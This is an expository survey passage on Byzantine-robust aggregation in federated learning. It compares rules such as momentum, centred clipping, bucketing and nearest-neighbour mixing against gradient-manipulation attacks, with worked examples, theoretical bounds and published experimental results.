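In the first situation, everyone is honest. A participant's gradient is usually x, but with 2% probability it is x − 7.07. Each round, a different group of about 20 participants sends the unusual value. The average gradient is x − 0.14, so the loss is lowest at x = 0.14.

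In the second situation, honest participants always send x and the loss is lowest at 0. The deviants send x − 7.07 as often as it would appear by chance in the first, so about 20 of them send it each round.

A server that ignores who sent each number receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. The imitation works as long as the random draw never requires more than 120 unusual values in a round. The proof shows that this condition holds for the whole run with probability at least one half.

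A server that keeps records could easily tell the two situations apart, because the unusual values are spread over all 1,000 participants in the first and always come from the same 120 in the second.

For a given μ, the theorem proves only that some error never disappears, although Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes describe the result as divergence. The theorem also requires at least 4(1 + ln t) deviants for a run of t rounds, which is 41 deviants for 10,000 rounds. It therefore does not cover experiments with five deviants among 25 participants, although the attacks in those experiments work in the same way.

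Methods can avoid the bound by keeping records of earlier rounds only if participants have fixed identities. If a different set of participants can be deviant in each round, as Chen and colleagues' threat model allows, the records don't help and the bound applies to every method. The same is true if deviants can leave and return under new names. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. A group of hospitals could do this, but an open training run like the one Lidin and colleagues describe has no list of approved members.

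### Momentum

The server does not have to keep the records itself. Each honest participant can send its momentum mᵢ, a running average, instead of its latest gradient gᵢ:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

Here β is a number below 1, unrelated to the trimmed mean's β. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99, roughly the last hundred.

Independent noise shrinks in this average, while a constant bias keeps its full size. If the model changes slowly, the standard deviation of the honest messages falls to about 23% of its original value with β = 0.9, and to about 7% with β = 0.99. With β = 0.99, a shift of one original standard deviation, which was invisible before averaging, is about 14 of the new standard deviations away from the honest average.

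In the example with 1,000 participants, someone who sends the unusual value in 2% of rounds has an average near x − 0.14, like everyone else, while someone who sends it every round averages x − 7.07.

Momentum reduces the damage from the attack but does not prevent it, because deviants can respond by making their shift smaller. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation of the honest messages is a fourteenth of what it is without momentum, so the bias deviants can hide falls by the same factor.

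Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule removes the permanent error. The average squared gradient over T rounds is then at most of order

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + δ)),

which goes to zero as T grows. Because δ is added to 1/n, deviants slow training down. With 25 participants and δ = 0.2, reaching a given accuracy takes about six times as many rounds as with no deviants, ignoring constants. The step size must also shrink and β must move closer to 1 as the planned run gets longer. For the theory, then, momentum is a necessary part of the defence, while most practitioners use it simply to speed up training.

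### Centred clipping

The same paper introduces a rule called centred clipping, which uses the server's own history as well. The server starts from v, its merged result from the previous round, and shortens any message that lies too far from it:

new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

The operator chooses the radius τ. The server leaves a message within τ of v unchanged and pulls any other message back to a distance of τ from v, so no participant can move the result by more than τ/n.

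In the running example of seven updates, with v = (0.8, 0.8) from the previous round and τ = 0.5, all five honest updates lie within τ of v. The two deviants at (10, −10) are about 14.2 away from v, so the server shortens each one's difference from v to length 0.5. The new result is about (1.04, 0.83), which is 0.17 from the honest mean. The plain mean is 4.06 from it, and the median is 0.14.

The rule takes only about as much computation as averaging. It sums one clipped vector per participant, so it can also run under secure aggregation, as RFA does. It never completely discards an honest participant's update, which matters when some honest participants have unusual data.

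The proven guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. It applies only when at most 10% of participants are deviant. At 10%, the limit on the squared error includes a term 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest messages, so the result could be 20 times as far from the honest average as two honest messages typically are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise these constants.

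The experiments went far beyond that range. A ResNet-20 network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, of whom five were deviant in most tests and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and under both Baruch's and Xie's attacks it performed almost as well as training without attackers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that momentum with centred clipping stops these two attacks, but the proof for centred clipping doesn't cover the conditions of those tests.

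### Attacks that use the memory too

Both of those attacks predate centred clipping. Özfatura and colleagues designed one against it that exploits its predictable centre. In each round, the server clips around its previous result, which participants can work out from how the shared model changed. If the deviants place their messages close to that point, the server doesn't clip them. Clipping depends only on distance, so the deviants can choose any direction. The attack pushes mostly at right angles to the direction of training, and the server's next centre then contains part of the error.

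Momentum helps this attack because it makes the reference point move slowly, so sideways pushes in successive rounds point in nearly the same direction. Even in Baruch's older attack, the cosine similarity between consecutive shifts rises from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 with β = 0.99.

With five deviants among 25 participants and the same mix of data for every participant, the new attack cut centred clipping's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35% at β = 0.99, a setting that had worked well against earlier attacks. The drop was 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 5% to 7% on Fashion-MNIST, so the harm depends heavily on how difficult the task is. The attackers in these tests knew all the honest participants' data, which few real attackers would know.

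As a fix, the same paper proposes that the server divide the participants into small groups, partly at random, and clip one group after another, moving the centre each time. Deviants can then no longer predict the centre for their own group. With β = 0.9, this came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. But the tests used attacks designed against other rules, as did the earlier tests in which centred clipping had performed well.

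Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, repeated the sideways attack with 30 participants on three tasks. Centred clipping failed completely on all three, and none of the other existing defences they tried was best on every task. They propose that the server run several rules in each round and keep the result that does best on 100 trusted examples. This kept the average accuracy loss across different attacks on two image tasks well below ten percentage points, even when 30% to 50% of participants were deviant. The lower bound on κ does not account for outside information such as these trusted examples. Yue and colleagues then built another attack that did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones.

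Checking each participant's history doesn't make a server safe either. One of the defences that Xie, Fang and Gong broke looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent over time. The deviant participants in their attack always push in the same direction, so they pass the check. Xie, Fang and Gong did not test participant momentum or centred clipping, so their results don't show how well those defences would have worked.

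Researchers still build defences on participant momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies the geometric median to participants' momentum in Muon, a newer training method. Its attacks use shifts proportional to the standard deviation of the honest momentum, so the shifts shrink when honest messages become less noisy. This makes the attacks a fairer test than one designed for raw gradients.

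*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) combines momentum with several robust rules when only some participants take part in each round. Deviants can then be a majority in some rounds by chance, and none of the rules withstood an attack in such rounds unless the server also clipped the updates. According to the work, other attacks might harm a method with clipping more than one without it.

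Momentum averages out noise that changes from round to round, but no choice of β removes lasting differences between participants, such as those of a hospital whose unusual patients produce unusual gradients every time. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) describes an attack that exploits such differences. The deviants find the direction in which honest gradients vary most and copy the honest participant whose gradient lies furthest along it. When Özfatura and colleagues gave the participants different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes, their attack stopped training from converging under centred clipping, the trimmed mean and the geometric median at every β they tried. Baruch's attack also became stronger, because lasting differences between honest participants make larger deviations harder to detect.

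## Honest participants that look deviant

Honest updates can differ so much that a robust rule fails even when nobody deviates. The median, the geometric median and Krum all pick a value in the middle of the updates. This works if most honest updates lie near their average, but that average can be far from every one of them.

### Failures without an attacker

*Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues, gives three examples in which every participant is honest and draws its data from the same source.

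In the simplest example, each participant sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. With an odd number of participants, the median, the geometric median and Krum all return the more common value, as they did when one deviant broke a tie between 50 honest participants on each side. Adding participants doesn't help, because one value is always more common. The guarantees allow this error because its square is only about equal to the variance of the honest updates.

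The trimmed mean again comes close to 0. Karimireddy and colleagues also list Bulyan among the rules that fail, but with f = 0 Bulyan returns the plain mean of all updates.

Another example uses a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, and the gap stays the same however many participants there are. A trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the values from each end gives about 1.34, because it cuts off the long upper tail. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median does not cover this distribution, because its skewness is infinite.

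The most realistic example uses an unbalanced version of the MNIST digits, in which half of the images show one digit, a quarter show another, and so on. Gradients from images of the same digit are much more alike than gradients from different digits, so the central gradient is nearly always from one of the two most common digits. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only those two of the ten digits.

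Larger batches can fix the problem in all three examples, because averages over many random values have a median close to their mean. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore think that median-type rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with language tasks and unbalanced data, where a few very large gradients are more common.

But larger batches don't help when participants hold different kinds of data. A children's hospital sends a gradient based on children, however many records it averages. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) sorted an imbalanced MNIST training set by digit and distributed it in blocks, so that most participants held only one or two digits. Without any deviants, the plain mean reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum, the median and the geometric median reached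 between 80% and 90%. When every participant had a random mix of images, all of these rules reached at least 97.7%.

Even the scores of 80% to 90% overstate how well the three rules work, because the test images were as unevenly distributed across digits as the training images. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised only the three most common would score about 88%.

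### The mimic attack

Deviants can make this problem worse without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, the copying attack mentioned earlier, they all send the update of one outlying honest participant in every round. With 20 honest participants and five deviants, that update makes up six of the 25 sent, so its share of the plain mean is 24% instead of the 5% it would have without the deviants.

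When deviant participants copy an honest participant's update, the server can't reject the copies as outliers, because the honest participant sent the same vector. The server could look for exact duplicates, but the deviants could avoid detection by adding a little noise to each copy. A bigger obstacle for them is that they need to see the honest participant's update or have similar data.

In a small example, twelve participants train a model with one parameter. Five honest participants send +1, five honest participants send −1, and two deviants copy one of the +1s. The honest mean is 0. The plain mean is 2/12, or about 0.17, and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end gives 0.25. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1, so two copies are enough to exclude the updates of half the honest participants from the result.

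### Bucketing

The repair that Karimireddy and colleagues propose mixes the updates before the server applies its usual rule.

1. The server puts the updates into random buckets of s each.
2. It averages the updates within each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

With s = 2, the twelve updates in the example form six pairs, whose averages can be −1, 0 or +1. Suppose three pairs contain one +1 and one −1, two contain only +1s and one contains only −1s. The six averages are then −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their median is 0, the honest mean. Over all possible pairings, the median is 0 about 85% of the time and 0.5 otherwise.

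Bucketing makes the honest vectors more alike. With s updates per bucket, the average squared distance between two honest bucket averages is 1/s of that between two honest updates. But as with Chen and colleagues' groups, one deviant participant can spoil a whole bucket, so the share of bad vectors can become s times as large.

Both changes affect the robustness coefficient κ. For the median with 100 participants and five deviants, the proven upper bound on κ is 4.5. Buckets of two leave 50 vectors, up to five of them bad, which raises the bound to 5.1. But bucketing also halves the variance, so the bound is roughly 2.5 relative to the variance of the original updates. If the server makes the buckets as large as the rule can tolerate, Krum and both kinds of median reach an error proportional to the share of deviants, as the trimmed mean already does without bucketing. These improvements hold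 on average over the random buckets, so an unlucky draw can do worse.

In the example, three deviants in three different buckets control half of the six bucket averages, which is enough to move the median anywhere. Without bucketing, it would take six deviants. In general, buckets of two lower the median's limit from one half of participants to one quarter. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, saw this loss of tolerance with 20 participants, where the rules they combined with bucketing failed once there were more than four deviants.

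The table shows the accuracy on MNIST in the tests by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, with s = 2. The first two columns are for runs with unequally common digits and no deviants. The last two are for runs with equally common digits, 25 participants and five deviants that used the mimic attack. The runs in the last two columns were much shorter, so even the plain mean scored lower.

| Rule | No deviants | No deviants, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
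|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped the three rules that needed it, though Krum still did badly under the mimic attack. No robust rule clearly beat the plain mean, which is unsurprising because the mimic attack targets robust rules. Centred clipping came closest, probably because it never discards an update.

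Another test had 20 participants, a few of which trained on flipped labels. These deviants had images of all ten digits, while each honest participant had images of only one or two. Without bucketing, Krum selected a deviant's update almost every time. The deviants' updates, though wrong, probably resembled each other more than the honest updates did. Bucketing spread Krum's choices more evenly over the participants.

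### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues propose a repair that does not use random buckets. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n new vectors.

In the example with twelve participants, n − f is 10. The ten updates nearest to a +1 are all seven +1s and three of the −1s, which average 0.4. The ten nearest to a −1 are all five −1s and five of the +1s, which average 0. After mixing, seven values are 0.4 and five are 0, so the median is 0.4. This is better than the median of 1 without mixing, but bucketing usually does better here.

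Mixing works better against deviants that stand out. If both deviants send 100, the ten updates nearest to any honest update are the ten honest ones, which average 0. Mixing therefore replaces each honest update with 0 and each deviant update with 20.2, so the median is exactly 0.

If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

The proof has three steps.

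1. The n − f nearest neighbours of an honest update include all but at most f of the honest updates. Any deviants among them have taken the place of honest updates that are at least as far away, so they can't shift the average by much.
2. This limits how far the mixed honest vectors lie from the honest mean. Their average squared distance from it is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. That figure includes both the spread that remains and any shift in their average.
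3. The robust rule multiplies the remaining spread by at most κ. Combining this with the shift gives the factor κ + 1.

Mixing lowers the median's proven bound from 4.5 to 2.3 when five of 100 participants are deviant, but raises it from 7.1 to 16.2 when four of 20 are. Wang and colleagues note that the bound improves only if the fraction of deviants, f/n, is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the bound without mixing. This threshold is always less than one ninth. Unlike bucketing, mixing doesn't reduce the number of vectors, so the combined rule still has a guarantee whenever deviants are a minority.

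The experimental results look much better than the bound. Allouah and colleagues ran their MNIST test with each rule alone and with each repair. The 17 participants held very different mixes of digits, and four were deviant. The table gives the lowest accuracy over five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
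| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Nearly a quarter of the participants were deviant, well above the theorem's limit of one ninth, so the theorem doesn't explain these gains. Bucketing was also close to its own limit, because four deviants can spoil four of the nine buckets. Each accuracy is the best the model reached during training, so the final models may have been worse.

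Mixing didn't always help. Under Baruch's attack, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. But under another attack it fell to 58% alone, while with mixing it never fell below 75%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would reasonably prefer mixing.

On CIFAR-10, two of the 17 participants were deviant. Under Baruch's attack with moderately different data, bucketing with the median or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while mixing did far better. Even when the participants had similar data, bucketing stayed at 10% with the median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median. Label flipping was a much weaker attack, and all the combinations learned a useful model under it.

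The CIFAR-10 comparison may be somewhat unfair to bucketing. The median and the trimmed mean gave identical results after bucketing, which suggests that the buckets held more than two updates each. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend buckets of two, which would have left fewer bad vectors.

### Why the limit can fall below one half

Neither repair can overcome a limit on the share of deviants that Allouah and colleagues prove in *Robust Distributed Learning*. The limit is 1/(2 + B²) when the variance of honest gradients can grow to B² times the square of their average. An example with 20 participants, five of them deviant, and a model with one parameter, w, shows why the limit is one quarter when B² = 2.

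- Ten participants have data that w doesn't affect, so their gradient is always 0.
- Five have the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0.
- Five have the loss ½(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a.

One of the two groups of five is deviant, and the server can't tell which. The right answer is therefore either 0 or a. Since a can be any number, the possible error has no limit.

Let u be the distance from w to the right answer. Five of the 15 honest participants have a gradient of size u, and the other ten have a gradient of 0. The average is u/3 and the variance is 2u²/9, twice the square of the average, so B² = 2. With only four deviants, the same construction would need 12 honest participants with a gradient of 0, and B² would be 3.

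The deviants only have to match in number the five honest participants whose data bear on w, not outnumber all the honest participants. The same could happen with a rare disease that only a few hospitals treat, because there may be as many deviants as participants with relevant records.

For convex losses, the assumption always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest participant's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of their average loss. If L is five times μ, then B² is 9 and the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. The limit may be higher for a particular problem, because a smaller B² may also satisfy the assumption.

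Deviants can also slow training before they reach the limit. In the proof for gradient descent, progress per step shrinks by a factor of 1 − κB². Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in a least-squares experiment, but leave open whether every algorithm must slow down.

A large model can help if it has enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so G² is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the permanent error then disappears if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the share of deviants and c is a constant that depends on the rule. With c = 1 and 10% deviants, B² must be below 1/6. They also found that B² fell as a neural network got wider. But the 20-participant example has G² = 0 and still fails, so fitting everyone's data doesn't remove the limit on deviants.

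### How much accuracy unequal data cost

Recent experiments show that aggregation rules can fail suddenly as participants' data become less alike. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 20 participants, six of them deviant. They sorted a fraction ρ of the images by digit before dealing them out, and distributed the rest at random. The table gives the lowest average accuracy over six attacks. Their version of Krum includes one more neighbour than the original.

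| Rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 87% | 53% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 75% | 34% | 10% |
| Krum | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric median | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Huber | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Truncated quadratic | 93% | 92% | 92% |

The median went from useful to worthless as the sorted share of the data rose from 50% to 70%. The 53% result in between is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

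Attacks that reversed gradients caused most of the failures. In one, the deviants sent the honest average multiplied by −7. The mimic attack did much less harm in these tests, perhaps because participants also used momentum. At ρ = 0.7, the median still reached 91% under the mimic attack, though Krum fell to 60%.

Nearest-neighbour mixing improved several rules up to ρ = 0.6, but with 30% deviants those rules failed once ρ exceeded 0.8. When honest updates lie far apart, more of an update's nearest neighbours can be deviants, so mixing spreads the deviants' influence.

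Of the last two rules in the table, Huber shortens distant updates and the truncated quadratic rule ignores them. Wang and colleagues prove that Huber is equivalent to centred clipping, and they propose the truncated quadratic rule. That rule starts from an estimate of the centre, moves the estimate using only the updates within a certain radius, and repeats. The server sets the radius from the median and the updates' typical distance from it.

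The proven upper bound on κ is 4.0 for both rules when 20% of participants are deviant, so the theory doesn't explain why only one failed. The attacks also existed before the new rule. Deviants that aimed just inside its radius might do more damage, as later attacks defeated centred clipping.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2026), Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues tested larger groups of 200 participants. In their most unequal setting, each image had a 90% chance of going to the group of participants assigned to its class. With 40% of participants sending reversed gradients on CIFAR-10, the best existing defence reached 56.2% accuracy and their own method, FedLAW, reached 59.4%. Training diverged with the geometric median and with centred clipping.

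### Whether discarding rare data is acceptable

An unusual update from an honest participant may be "a valuable source of specialized data", as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi put it, but it may look just like an attack. Researchers disagree about what a server should do with such an update.

Wang and colleagues' truncated quadratic rule gives no weight to an honest update that looks deviant. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy this loses. At ρ = 0.7 under the mimic attack, Huber reached 95.7% and the truncated quadratic rule 92.6%. When the deviants sent random noise, the difference was only half a point. When they sent reversed gradients, Huber fell to 10% while the truncated quadratic rule reached 94%. An operator who expects attacks like reversed gradients has good reason to accept a three-point loss.

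But those figures cover ten digits that are about equally common. When some classes are rare, overall accuracy can stay high even if the model no longer recognises them. A model that recognises only two digits scores about 75% on the lopsided test set, but it would score 20% if every digit counted equally. A hospital that joined a collaboration for help with rare diseases would care more about the equally weighted score.

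Parsa and colleagues object to weighting participants equally, even if the server has removed every deviant. The remaining participants may have few examples of some labels, and equal weights don't correct for this. FedLAW therefore learns a weight for each participant along with the model. In each round, the server sends out a trial model, and the participants return their losses and gradients. The server raises the weights of participants whose gradients agree with the merged gradient, lowers the weights of those with high losses, and sets the lowest weights to zero.

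This method could work against its own purpose, because a participant with rare cases is likely to have a high loss and a gradient unlike the others', and both reduce the participant's weight. The main results give overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model got better at rare labels.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single shared model is the wrong goal when participants have different data. In its method, participants share the layers that turn an input into useful features, but each trains its own final layer, called a head. The server applies a robust rule only to the updates for the shared layers. A hospital with unusual patients can then adapt its predictions without needing other participants' updates to match its own.

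The permanent error caused by differences between participants provably disappears under this arrangement. The honest updates to the shared layers become more alike as the features improve and participants collect more data. The proof assumes that one set of features suits every honest participant. If a hospital's patients require features that no other participant needs, its updates to the shared layers will still look deviant.

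## Local training, sampled participants and realistic numbers of attackers

Most of the guarantees so far apply when the server receives one gradient from every participant in every round. In federated averaging, participants take many local steps before they report, and the server usually receives updates from only a small random sample of them each round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how both differences affect a server that uses a robust rule.

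### Many local steps

Suppose an honest participant takes K steps of size γ from the shared model. Its update is −γ times the sum of K noisy gradients. If the noise in each gradient has variance σ², the noise in their average has variance σ²/K, which makes it harder for deviants to pass off their changes as noise. Momentum has the same effect, but it averages across rounds, while local steps average within a single round, so a phone that takes part only a few times can't build up a useful average with momentum.

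The drawback of local training is drift. After the first step, each participant computes gradients at its own updated model instead of the shared one. Suppose two participants have the losses ½(w − 1)² and 2w². Their average loss is lowest at w = 0.2. If each trains to its own minimum, they arrive at 1 and 0, and the mean is 0.5 instead of 0.2, even though both participants are honest.

Allouah and colleagues prove that, over a long run, the average squared gradient falls to a level of order

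κ(σ²/K + G²).

If σ² is 30 times G², going from one local step to 30 lowers this expression from 31κG² to 2κG². Further steps can at most halve it, because the differences between participants' data remain. An earlier analysis gave a bound that grew in proportion to K.

Drift is missing from the expression because the theorem requires very small steps. When the server adds the merged update at full strength, γK can be at most 1/(36L), where L bounds how fast the gradients change. All K steps together then move a copy about as far as one gradient step of that size. Under this condition, local steps work like a larger mini-batch. McMahan and colleagues needed 35 rounds instead of 820 because their copies moved much further between merges, which the theorem doesn't cover.

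The full bound also has large constants. It contains the term 990κG², whereas the bound for one exact gradient per round contains κG². The full bound is therefore better evidence of how the error depends on K than of how large the error will be.

In the experiments, 150 participants took between 5 and 35 local steps per round. They trained on CIFAR-10, with 15 deviants, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, with 30. More local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. But the step size was inversely proportional to the number of local steps, so these tests also kept the participants' copies of the model close together.

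### Merging only once

At the other extreme, participants can train to completion and let the server merge the results a single time. Yin and colleagues analyse this version too. Each machine finds the parameters that minimise the loss on its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of those parameters. In their notation, with n data points on each of m machines and a fraction α of deviants, the error is of order

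α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n,

the same as for the median of gradients over many rounds. The proof covers only quadratic losses, such as the squared error in linear regression.

A model with one parameter shows why. A machine's quadratic loss has the form ½hw² + pw + c, where h and p are averages over its n data points, and the minimum is at w = −p/h. Both averages typically lie within about 1/√n of their true values. The machine's estimate of w therefore differs from the correct value by a weighted sum of those two errors, plus a remainder of order 1/n. The weighted sum is an average over data points, so its distribution is nearly normal and centred on zero, and the median over many machines lands close to the correct value. The remainder can shift the median slightly to one side, which is where the 1/n comes from.

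With many parameters, the same formula holds with a matrix in place of h. For most other losses, no formula gives the minimum, so we can't use this argument to show how the machines' answers are distributed. Neural networks also have many minima, so two machines may end up in different ones.

The theorem also assumes that each machine's loss has a single minimum, which in linear regression requires at least as many data points as parameters, and that all the data come from the same source. In the drift example, the two honest answers are 1 and 0, and no median of them is reliably near 0.2.

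Merging only once relaxes the requirement on the number of machines, which then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, because the median must be accurate at one point instead of at every model training might pass through.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with logistic regression, whose loss isn't quadratic. One of the ten machines trained on random labels. The mean of the ten models reached 83.7% accuracy and the median 89.0%, compared with 91.8% for the mean when no machine deviated. So the method can work even where its theorem doesn't apply, at least when the loss is convex and the machines have similar data.

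### When deviants fill the sample

Sampling causes a separate problem, because a small minority of the population can be a majority of one round's sample. Suppose 10% of a large population is deviant and the server draws ten participants per round. On average, one of them is deviant. The probability that five or more are is about 0.0016, which sounds negligible. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the probability that it happens at least once is

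1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8.

Once deviants make up half the sample, no rule can guarantee anything, and if the server aggregates with a median, they can move the shared model wherever they like. If the server drew only one participant per round, a run would succeed only if every participant drawn were honest. With 90% of participants honest, the chance of that over 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40,000.

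Allouah and colleagues give a sample size that avoids this. Let β be the deviant share of the population, T the number of rounds and p the probability with which the whole run should be safe. The server should draw at least

ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D + 2

participants per round, where D = ½ ln(1 / (4β(1 − β))) and the server rounds the fraction up. D measures how different a population with a share β of deviants is from an evenly split one, so it shrinks to zero as β approaches one half. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of T, so ten times as many rounds add only a few participants.

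The middle column below shows the formula's results for 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99. The last column shows a second threshold, beyond which a larger sample no longer improves the order of the error that deviants cause. If a federation has fewer participants than a sample size in the table, the server uses all of them.

| Deviant share | Smallest safe sample | Sample at which gains level off |
|---|---|---|
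| 10% | 28 | 389 |
| 20% | 60 | 196 |
| 30% | 150 | 325 |
| 40% | 634 | 1,292 |

The formula somewhat overestimates how many participants must be sampled. For a deviant share of 10%, it gives 28, while a direct binomial calculation gives 19. But Allouah and colleagues also prove that a sample smaller by more than a constant factor fails too often, so no method that samples at random can do much better.

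The smallest safe sample allows only a weak guarantee. With 28 participants per round, the proof requires a rule that withstands 13 deviants, although the average number is 2.8. A trimmed mean would keep only the two middle values in each coordinate, and the lower bound on κ, f/(n − 2f), is 6.5. With 389 participants, the rule needs to withstand only 71 deviants, and the bound falls to 0.29. Chen, Zhang and Huang measured the harm done by setting f too high, but here the operator can't avoid that harm even when the true share of deviants is known.

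In a test on FEMNIST with 30 deviants among 150 participants, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 per round. The formula gives a required sample of 57.

### How many attackers are plausible

A deviant share of 10% is low for this research. Fang and colleagues let the attacker control 20% of the participants, and a worked example by Baruch and colleagues had 24 deviant participants out of 50. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such numbers are unrealistic for systems in use. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard Gboard with federated learning.

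Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Buying that many cheap phones at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to hide it from security software and keep its code compatible with a frequently changing app. Someone able to do that could make more money by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of installations, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

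Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the plausible share at 0.01% at most for attackers who break into devices and choose the updates directly, and 0.1% at most for those who can only tamper with the training data. They based these figures on published surveys and discussions among experts, not on counts of real attacks. At 0.1%, the formula of Allouah and colleagues gives a required sample of only seven participants.

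They tested both kinds of attacker on three datasets with between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, and the server sampled 25 to 50 participants per round. They report that even the plain mean "converges with high accuracy". Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants trained on false labels, and to 82.9% when 0.01% chose their updates directly. The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST, where the loss from the direct attack is ten percentage points in the introduction and about two in the results section.

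These figures are misleading for direct attacks on the plain mean, because the study scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that trains well and then collapses keeps its good score. The deviants multiplied their updates by numbers as large as 10²⁰, and according to the paper, the model learns nothing more once the server draws one of them. With 50 draws per round and 0.01% deviants, that happens in about one round in 200, and almost certainly at some point in 1,000 rounds. An operator could go back to a saved copy of the model, but would need some defence before continuing to train it.

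Norm bounding is a sufficient defence and takes very little computation. The server shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length and then takes the mean. With up to 1% of participants deviant, this kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, about as well as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% deviants, the strongest direct attack reduced accuracy by less than five points under norm bounding and had no effect under the other two rules. Limiting how many examples each participant may contribute also worked well against tampered data.

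The damage deviants can do depends heavily on their share of the participants. Suppose the honest updates each have length 1 but partly cancel, so that their mean has length 0.3, and the deviants send updates of length 1 in the opposite direction to that mean. If deviants are 0.1% of the participants, the merged step has length 0.299. At 20% it shrinks to 0.04, and at 25% it points backwards.

Without attackers, norm bounding also matched the plain mean's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants, as did the trimmed mean. The median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Krum and Bulyan require n²d operations, which is a further reason to avoid them when a server merges thousands of phones' updates per round.

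All this makes a strong case that an operator with millions of phones should start with a length limit, but the case depends on two assumptions. The first is that the operator can keep out fake accounts, since otherwise a single attacker can pose as any number of participants. The second is that deviance comes from attackers who must pay for each device. A faulty software release violates the second assumption, because it can corrupt the updates of every phone that installs it.

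Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct attacks unlikely in groups of hospitals or banks, because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained systems. But if one of five hospitals maps its diagnostic labels wrongly, 20% of the participants are already deviant. Honest mistakes in a small group can thus easily produce the high percentages used in the research, even though those percentages are unrealistic for hostile phones.

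The study also covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy. An attacker who wants a model to fail on a few chosen inputs may need far less influence.

### What benchmarks compare

Choosing a rule from the published tests is hard because most defences face a handful of attacks under conditions their own designers picked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *SoK* and offer a common test bed, FLPoison, which can run 15 attacks and 17 defences under three versions of federated training and with varying degrees of similarity between participants' data.

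Their survey covers eight attacks in which deviants manipulate their updates to disrupt training. Seven come from work on single gradients, and only Fang and colleagues' attack was designed for participants that take many local steps, as they do in federated averaging. Krum, the median and the geometric median largely stop simple attacks such as random noise, so success against these attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

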